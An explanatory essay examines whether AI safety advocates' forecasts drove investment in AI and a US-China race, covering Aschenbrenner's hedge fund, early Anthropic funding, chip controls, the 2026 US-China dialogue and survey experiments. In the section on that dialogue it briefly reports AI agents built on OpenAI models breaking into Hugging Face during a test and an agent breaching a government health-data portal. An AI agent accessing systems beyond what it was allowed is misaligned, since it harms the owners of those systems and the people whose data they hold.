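The fund started with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German report for investors. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. It returned 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, and by early July it controlled about $45 billion, counting borrowed money and private holdings.

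The fund had bought about four dollars' worth of shares for every dollar of its own, so a fall in AI shares that month nearly destroyed it. CNA's *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout* reported on 30 July that Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, had taken over most of the fund's listed shares. The fund still had about $10 billion, mostly in private companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) puts the loss for the third quarter at 65%, but the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

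In a filing on 16 November, the hedge fund disclosed its listed holdings as of the end of September. The largest by far was a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports. The fund also held about $92 million in four smaller companies, and options on shares worth about a billion dollars. SharonAI's shares lost 58% of their value in October.

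Reports conflict on whether the hedge fund Situational Awareness sold its stake in Anthropic. Reuters' sources said in July that the fund had kept it. In August, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the fund had sold it. In November, HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* (2026) described Anthropic as still the fund's largest position. The fund may have sold only part of its stake.

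Most of these purchases did not directly finance any AI development. When the fund bought shares in Intel or Broadcom on the stock exchange, the money went to the previous owners. A company benefits indirectly if demand pushes up its share price, because it can then raise the same amount by issuing fewer new shares. One fund can't help Broadcom much this way, but it might help a small company like SharonAI, which needs outside capital to buy chips. Buying private stakes can finance development more directly, depending on the seller. If the fund bought new shares from Anthropic, the money could pay for training models, but if it bought them from an early employee, the money went to that employee.

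A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that with a fund this size "you're meaningfully providing capital", and complained that talk of a race to AGI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim about capital seems exaggerated. The $1.5 billion the fund then managed was less than 0.4% of what the four big technology companies spent in 2025. Even its peak of $45 billion equals about 6% of what they plan to spend in 2026, and much of the $45 billion was borrowed money invested in shares bought from other investors.

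Aschenbrenner may have had more effect by influencing how other people invested. When the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek triggered a sell-off in January 2025, his fund bought shares. Graham Duncan, an investor in and adviser to the fund, told Fortune that a large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." If so, professional investors acted on a forecaster's word. But Duncan has an interest in telling the story, and the technology fund only kept shares it already owned.

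### The first $700 million for Anthropic

Smaller sums mattered more in 2021 and 2022, because they bought new shares and so went directly to a developer. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in Anthropic's $124 million round in May 2021. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's FTX and his associates. Bankman-Fried was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, and Aschenbrenner was working for his charity. FTX collapsed that November, and much of the money turned out to have belonged to its customers. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion.

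People close to the safety community therefore supplied most of Anthropic's first $704 million. Frontier AI was much cheaper in 2022, so the money went further than it would have in 2025, when it would have been less than 0.2% of the four companies' capital spending. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, it would have paid for GPT-4's entire cluster with $200 million left over. It was enough to put a new competitor at the frontier before the largest companies became interested. Google then invested about $300 million around the beginning of 2023, and Amazon invested $8 billion over the next two years.

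The investors' reasons are only partly known. Tallinn wanted to displace money from investors who were careless about safety. FTX's motives are harder to judge, because either an effective altruist worried about AI or a speculator looking for a high return could have bought the same shares.

### Customers, revenue and fear of missing out

The simplest explanation for the rest of the money is that ChatGPT showed there was a market. The timing supports this, because the boom was well under way before Aschenbrenner published. He reports that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips had risen from about $14 billion to about $90 billion a year over the previous twelve months. He also writes that ChatGPT "unleashed the AI boom", and he gives a conventional account of investment, in which companies spend if they expect the returns to justify it. OpenAI's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in February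 2024 and had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

The commercial explanation and the one that blames the safety community partly overlap, because founders who talked about safety built the company that released ChatGPT. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded partly from the money ChatGPT attracted that the AI safety community had created the AGI race. Blaming the community for a product is different from blaming it for forecasts, since an investor who tried ChatGPT and saw a business did not need to hear that AGI was inevitable.

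But current sales don't fully explain spending at this level. Axios reports that the largest technology companies argue they have to keep spending to stay ahead in the AI race, even as their cash flows shrink. On a podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He said Meta would be poorly positioned if it planned for superintelligence in five years and it turned out to be possible in three.

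This is good evidence that short timelines influence very large budgets. It is much weaker evidence against the safety community, because Zuckerberg has never belonged to it. He could have got his dates from his own researchers, from rivals' announcements or from watching the models improve. Friedman and Gross, who helped to start Aschenbrenner's fund, went to work for Meta in 2025, so the essay could have influenced the budget through them. But that connection is conjecture, and Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars on AI by then.

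### What bond markets expect

If most investors had accepted that AGI would arrive by 2027, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should have risen. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explained why in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so they want to lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next few decades.

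In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means investors either expected less consumption growth than before or thought extreme outcomes less likely, including both extinction and an economy without scarcity. Neither fits the idea that each new model convinced more investors that AGI was near. However, the study covers a limited number of releases, and much other news affects bond yields over several weeks.

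Real yields have changed little since the essay appeared. Dubach puts the real yield on ten-year US government bonds at about 2% then and 2.0% to 2.4% in May 2026. Aschenbrenner had described a bet on real rates above 10% as a long shot that would cost money while he waited.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) count $380 billion of capital expenditure by the five largest American technology firms in 2025 and cite forecasts of about double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match the spending. Their model can account for the increase projected through 2027 only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

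So the companies are betting on a very large payoff from AI, while bondholders as a group don't seem to expect the end of the ordinary economy. These positions are consistent if most of the capital came from people who think AI will be an extremely good business. An AI sector 2.7 times as productive could earn a great deal without hundreds of millions of automated researchers. On this evidence, forecasts of AGI by 2027 persuaded some investors and perhaps a few chief executives, but not the market as a whole.

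### Whether warnings work as advertising

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, calls three theories about AI companies' extinction warnings clearly false. A popular one is that the companies issue the warnings to sell their products, because software that could kill everybody must be good enough for office work. The others are that the warnings distract from present harms and that they help big companies get their rivals banned.

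Alexander argues first that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Second, he argues that the company leaders were worried before they had companies, citing Amodei's conversation with Yudkowsky in 2013. He also points to people who risked a fortune to speak out, such as Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement at OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and so is defending friends, but anyone can check these facts, and they are hard to reconcile with a marketing plot.

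These arguments address a charge about motive, but a sincere warning can still attract investors, perhaps more effectively than a cynical one. An investor has more reason to believe AI is powerful when a scientist with no shares in an AI company warns that it could overpower humanity than when a chief executive does. Alexander's third argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", is more relevant to whether the warnings drew investment, because it implies that frightening people is a poor way to raise money.

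There is little evidence on whether these forecasts drew investment, and it points both ways. Hassabis's warning seems to have helped interest Musk in DeepMind, and *Situational Awareness* described both danger and opportunity and attracted investors to a fund. But investors clearly don't need warnings of doom to fund AI. The four companies that spend the most rarely talk about extinction, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

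Warnings that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may help sales, but calls to slow down threaten them. According to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), investors began to worry about a slowdown after Amodei and Altman spoke in September 2026 about pacing development. AI shares fell sharply in October. The two men's comments can't explain the whole fall, because investors were also worried about companies' debts and, more recently, about the American midterm elections and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

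The comments did not scare away every investor. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about two months after Amodei's essay, at an offer price of $83, and closed at $91.88 on 27 November. Buyers could consider the company's years of rapidly growing revenue as well as his warnings.

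## Whether safety arguments drew governments into a race

Governments can change the AI race in ways investors can't, such as cutting off a rival's chip supply or funding a national programme. If safety advocates persuaded officials that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, they may have affected the race far more than by investing in Anthropic.

The most detailed account of how Washington came to see itself in a race with China is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The author discloses this and names the foundation among those who shaped the policies under criticism, so the funding does not seem to have kept the foundation from being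 criticised. The funding could still have affected how the article divides the blame, most of which goes to technology companies. The article draws on a then-unpublished academic paper that the author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had already warned about race narratives in his 2018 paper with Cave.

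### Fear of China from 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as important as the space race.

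American companies soon used this fear to their advantage. In 2018, after a political consultancy misused Facebook data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

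These men had money at stake, but that doesn't prove they were insincere, and the Pentagon might have spent as much without their warnings. None of them spoke for the safety community. Their arguments also don't depend on AGI being near, since a general who wants better targeting software than China's has reason to hurry either way.

### Altman's report of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Transformer reports that one official concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

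Two years earlier, Altman had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk, with Google as the rival to beat. Andrew Marantz, one of the *New Yorker* reporters, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that when OpenAI compared AI to the bomb, China took the place of the Nazis in discussions of national security, and Google took it in discussions of business. Musk was worried about Chinese theft that year, which hardly suggests he thought China had a vast AGI programme of its own.

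When Sam Altman asked officials to fund OpenAI, he told them that a rival state was racing to build AGI. They seem not to have believed him, and OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019 instead. It would be hard to blame safety advocates for the claim, since Altman used it to seek money for his own company.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The safety community's influence is easier to trace in the export controls on chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to a *WIRED* report cited by Transformer, the key work came from a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched extinction risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity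 Institute. The others were Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

Matheny had also worked at the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2021 the commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, the think tank Matheny went on to run. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency.

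People with links to the safety community therefore held jobs in which they could influence the controls. What they argued in those jobs is less clear. Transformer connects only Matheny with research on existential risk, and a foundation that funds a think tank doesn't necessarily dictate its advice. The administration publicly justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Those reasons were sufficient for anyone who regarded China as an adversary. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the policy of containing China, but also that key officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls.

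The controls were meant to slow one of the contestants, so whether they made the race worse is a separate question. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader safer, but that gain can disappear if the controls convince each side that the other means to dominate it. Controls can also push the other side to become self-sufficient. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

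### Short timelines in the Biden administration

Transformer reports that three ideas became popular among US policymakers after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The safety community had discussed all three for years, and Bostrom had written about the last in *Superintelligence*. Officials could have worked out for themselves that AI would matter in a war, but they are less likely to have arrived at all three ideas independently.

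In January 2025 Axios reporters described their private conversations with Biden's senior officials. They wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes more of the passage, in which the reporters acknowledge that the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell address that month, in which he warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development.

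This is the best evidence that safety ideas helped make a government want to race. Transformer names Open Philanthropy's grantees among the groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. But it also names Schmidt and his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Schmidt would have worried about China without the safety community's influence.

U.S. officials also acted on the safety community's warning that advanced AI might be dangerous whoever built it. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. A critic who attributes officials' fear of China to the community's influence should attribute this order to it as well.

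### *Situational Awareness* and the Commission's proposal

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). The proposal was much like the government project Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*.

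Some of the evidence suggests that the essay led to the proposal. *Against racing to AGI* says that the essay has "reportedly" been influential in US policy circles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such a programme, mentions the essay and the Commission's proposal in adjacent sentences. The study took a year and included interviews with more than 100 specialists, among them intelligence professionals, which gave a good opportunity to learn what people in Washington were reading. It says that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner.

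But neither work traces the proposal to the essay. They show only that the essay came first, that the proposal resembles it, and that the essay was generally seen as influential. To show that the essay led to the proposal, a critic would need the Commission's drafts, its staff's correspondence, or testimony from a member who changed his mind after reading Aschenbrenner.

The idea could have reached the Commission in other ways. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison with intelligence officials in 2017. Andreessen, one of the safety community's fiercest opponents, compared AGI to the atomic bomb and complained about poor security at American AI companies in March 2024, three months before the essay (Fortune, 2024). Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, advised Karp at Palantir, which had been warning about China for years.

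The proposal has also had little direct effect so far, since Congress had still not paid for such a programme by May 2026.

### The securitisation critique

When someone securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, much depends on whose survival they say is at stake. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten efforts to address threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. He found that they tended to fail when the great powers put national survival first. In the 1940s, for instance, proposals for international control of atomic energy failed because the great powers feared falling behind in an arms race.

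Critics of *Situational Awareness* say that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe. By one count, he mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to AGI's danger to humanity, while three describe a race with China. The critics argue that once officials believe the nation's survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them, and a moratorium or a joint international project becomes very hard to propose. They also think the safety community has enough access to governments to persuade them to see the danger either as a threat to humanity or as a race with China, so they regard his emphasis on the race as a wasted opportunity.

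Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that the rivalry was at least seven years old when he wrote, and that ignoring a real competitor would not have removed it. He also argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful at the most dangerous stage. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him here, as long as the effort to gain the lead doesn't increase enmity.

Sears's cases may also have another explanation. Perhaps states cooperated on the ozone layer because replacing the chemicals that damaged it was fairly cheap, and failed to cooperate on atomic energy because they were already bitter rivals. If so, the language of national survival was partly a result of the rivalry. It may still have made compromise harder, but ten very different cases can't show by how much.

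National security arguments do not always favour racing. In 2025 Schmidt and Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety advocate who directs the Center for AI Safety. The paper calls superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Yet it opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI, as Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports, because a bid for exclusive control could provoke China into retaliating, possibly with a cyberattack. Hendrycks's position is a good defence of the safety community, but a weaker defence of Aschenbrenner, who wanted the government project.

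### A race without imminent AGI

Donald Trump's second administration provides the best evidence against the charge. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, said R1 proved Trump right, because in issuing the order Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. A day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

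Several of Trump's officials wanted to win the AI race while denying that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. To David Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". It called for fewer regulations, faster data centre construction and more government use of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

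These officials' views on AGI affected how they raced. An official who thinks one country is about to gain permanent supremacy has reason to deny its rival every useful chip, while one who wants a large share of the world market can count chip sales as winning. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, and the administration allowed some sales. Expecting AGI soon seems to have made Washington's policy towards China more restrictive, but the government wanted to win even when its officials didn't expect AGI soon.

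This test is imperfect because Trump's officials inherited a race that Biden's had already intensified, and they might otherwise have cared less about it. But they had other reasons to race. Sacks had invested in AI companies, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Andreessen's firm had also paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, California's safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China to support every proposal, including weaker copyright rules for training data.

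*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that senators from both parties described AI as a competition with China at a hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the hearing and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

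Here, talk of an AI race supported the second form of the charge, because it discouraged rules that might slow companies down. But the people who made this argument were mostly trying to defeat laws that safety advocates wanted.

### Whether China was racing to AGI

If China was already racing to AGI, American advocates of a race may have described the situation correctly. If it wasn't, they made the kind of false prediction that Merton thought could come true because people acted on it.

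China's published plans contain little sign of a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. It aims to spread AI applications through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", with less suggestion of a machine that surpasses people.

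The Chinese government's actions and Chinese companies' funding both fit these documents. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. He adds that they make much of their progress by training on the answers of American models, and infers that they would probably slow down if American companies did. Hyams is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, but the estimate comes from Epoch AI.

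Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a sharper version of the same point, that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

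The opposing case starts with the possibility that China's leaders are hiding their intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges that policy debates in Beijing are closed, so outsiders have to infer its aims from public statements and successive drafts of rules. A secret AGI programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Their companies' low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition, in which case they might spend far more if they could. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) concludes that there are two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers.

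The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "race". China has openly wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, but a country can compete hard for industrial and military advantage without expecting a single AI system to decide who wins. The public evidence fits that kind of competition better than a rush to build superintelligence, though it can't rule out a secret effort. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American claim that the two countries are in a race becomes widely accepted.

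There is already some evidence of that effect on a smaller scale. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

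### Whether racing serves a state's interest

*Against racing to AGI* argues that the United States should not simply try to win the race, even if China joins it or seems about to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the usual case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's safety depends on who controls it, and a competitor is already racing or probably will. They accept all four for the sake of argument when they list the dangers of haste, and later challenge the second and fourth.

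In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. But racing is worth less, even to the winner, because of the risks of losing control of an AGI built in a hurry and of provoking a war. The last row of the table uses invented figures to account for these risks.

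| One state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, on the usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after allowing for the dangers | 2.5 | 1 |

With the lower figures, a state does best to race if its rival races and hold back otherwise. It should therefore race only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one in three. A persuasive but mistaken story about a Chinese AGI programme could be enough to raise a government's estimate above that threshold.

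Supporters of racing usually answer that China would race whatever America did, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post in the safety community's debate. If so, American restraint would achieve nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. They argue convincingly that assuming the worst does harm, but a government would still need a way to check whether the other side was holding back.

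### The US-China dialogue of 2026

In the spring of 2026 Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

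When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed on an alert channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' descriptions. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both said it was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name doesn't mean he accepts the safety community's forecasts. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording".

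Recent accidents gave both governments a practical reason to talk. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that similar break-ins could trigger an alert. He notes that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

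Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that they will go on competing. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

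Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese summary does promise more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials have held the separate exchange both governments promised for November.

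The American and Chinese governments both act as if AI will keep getting more powerful, and that belief now underlies both an accident hotline and a contest over chips. Nothing they have announced would slow development in either country. At the summit where he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent still calls America's lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

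## What survey experiments and strategy games show

Experiments let researchers separate the effect of a message about AI from everything else going on at the time, because they choose at random who gets the message. They can't do this using only records of what officials read and later did. Researchers have run several such experiments, but mostly on members of the public.

### Messages about an arms race

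In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Every respondent in its arms race experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

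- The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

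*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's report, found that only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. This warning made people less keen to race, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. That figure is probably a fall in the average rating, not in the number of supporters. The call to stay ahead of China did not measurably increase support for spending.

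This is mildly good news for people who warn about races, but the result may be fragile. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. Even if no article had an effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5% level. Hawking's article carried the same warning about war and had no clear effect. The experiment also can't show how believing in a race affects people, because everyone, including the control group, had just read that one was beginning. Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz's money, helped pay for the research.

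Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. Opinion seems mixed. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% call it extremely or very important that the United States leads the world in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can hold both views if they want the United States to lead but care more about stricter rules.

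### Messages about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiments on warnings of catastrophe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

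The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines. The *p*-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | First result | Result in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (*p* below 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
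| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* below 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only possible sign of distraction was that people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and this effect disappeared in the larger third study. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

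*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair conclusion about the public's worries, at least in the minutes after people read some headlines. But a government could spend its limited time on extinction risk and neglect discrimination, even if voters worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

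Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't show whether readers who become more worried about extinction then invest in an AI company, campaign for a pause or do nothing, so they leave most of the charge against safety advocates untested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rightly treats the claim that warnings about extinction increase investment as separate from the claim that they distract from present harms. It also suggests that the boom after ChatGPT may have made people worry about extinction, rather than the reverse.

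Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings that AI could cause human extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, safety advocates may have frightened investors and engineers, who already followed AI closely, more than the voters who could have demanded a slowdown.

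Good news about AI may do more to weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Critics fear the same shifts from talk of inevitable AGI, but this experiment produced them with optimism about a different subject.

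### Messages that AI is coming soon

Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the arms race experiment, and Anil Menon came closer to testing the effect of short timelines. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly gave 2,440 US adults different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs. The dates did not meaningfully change support for government measures such as retraining, or expectations of when jobs would disappear.

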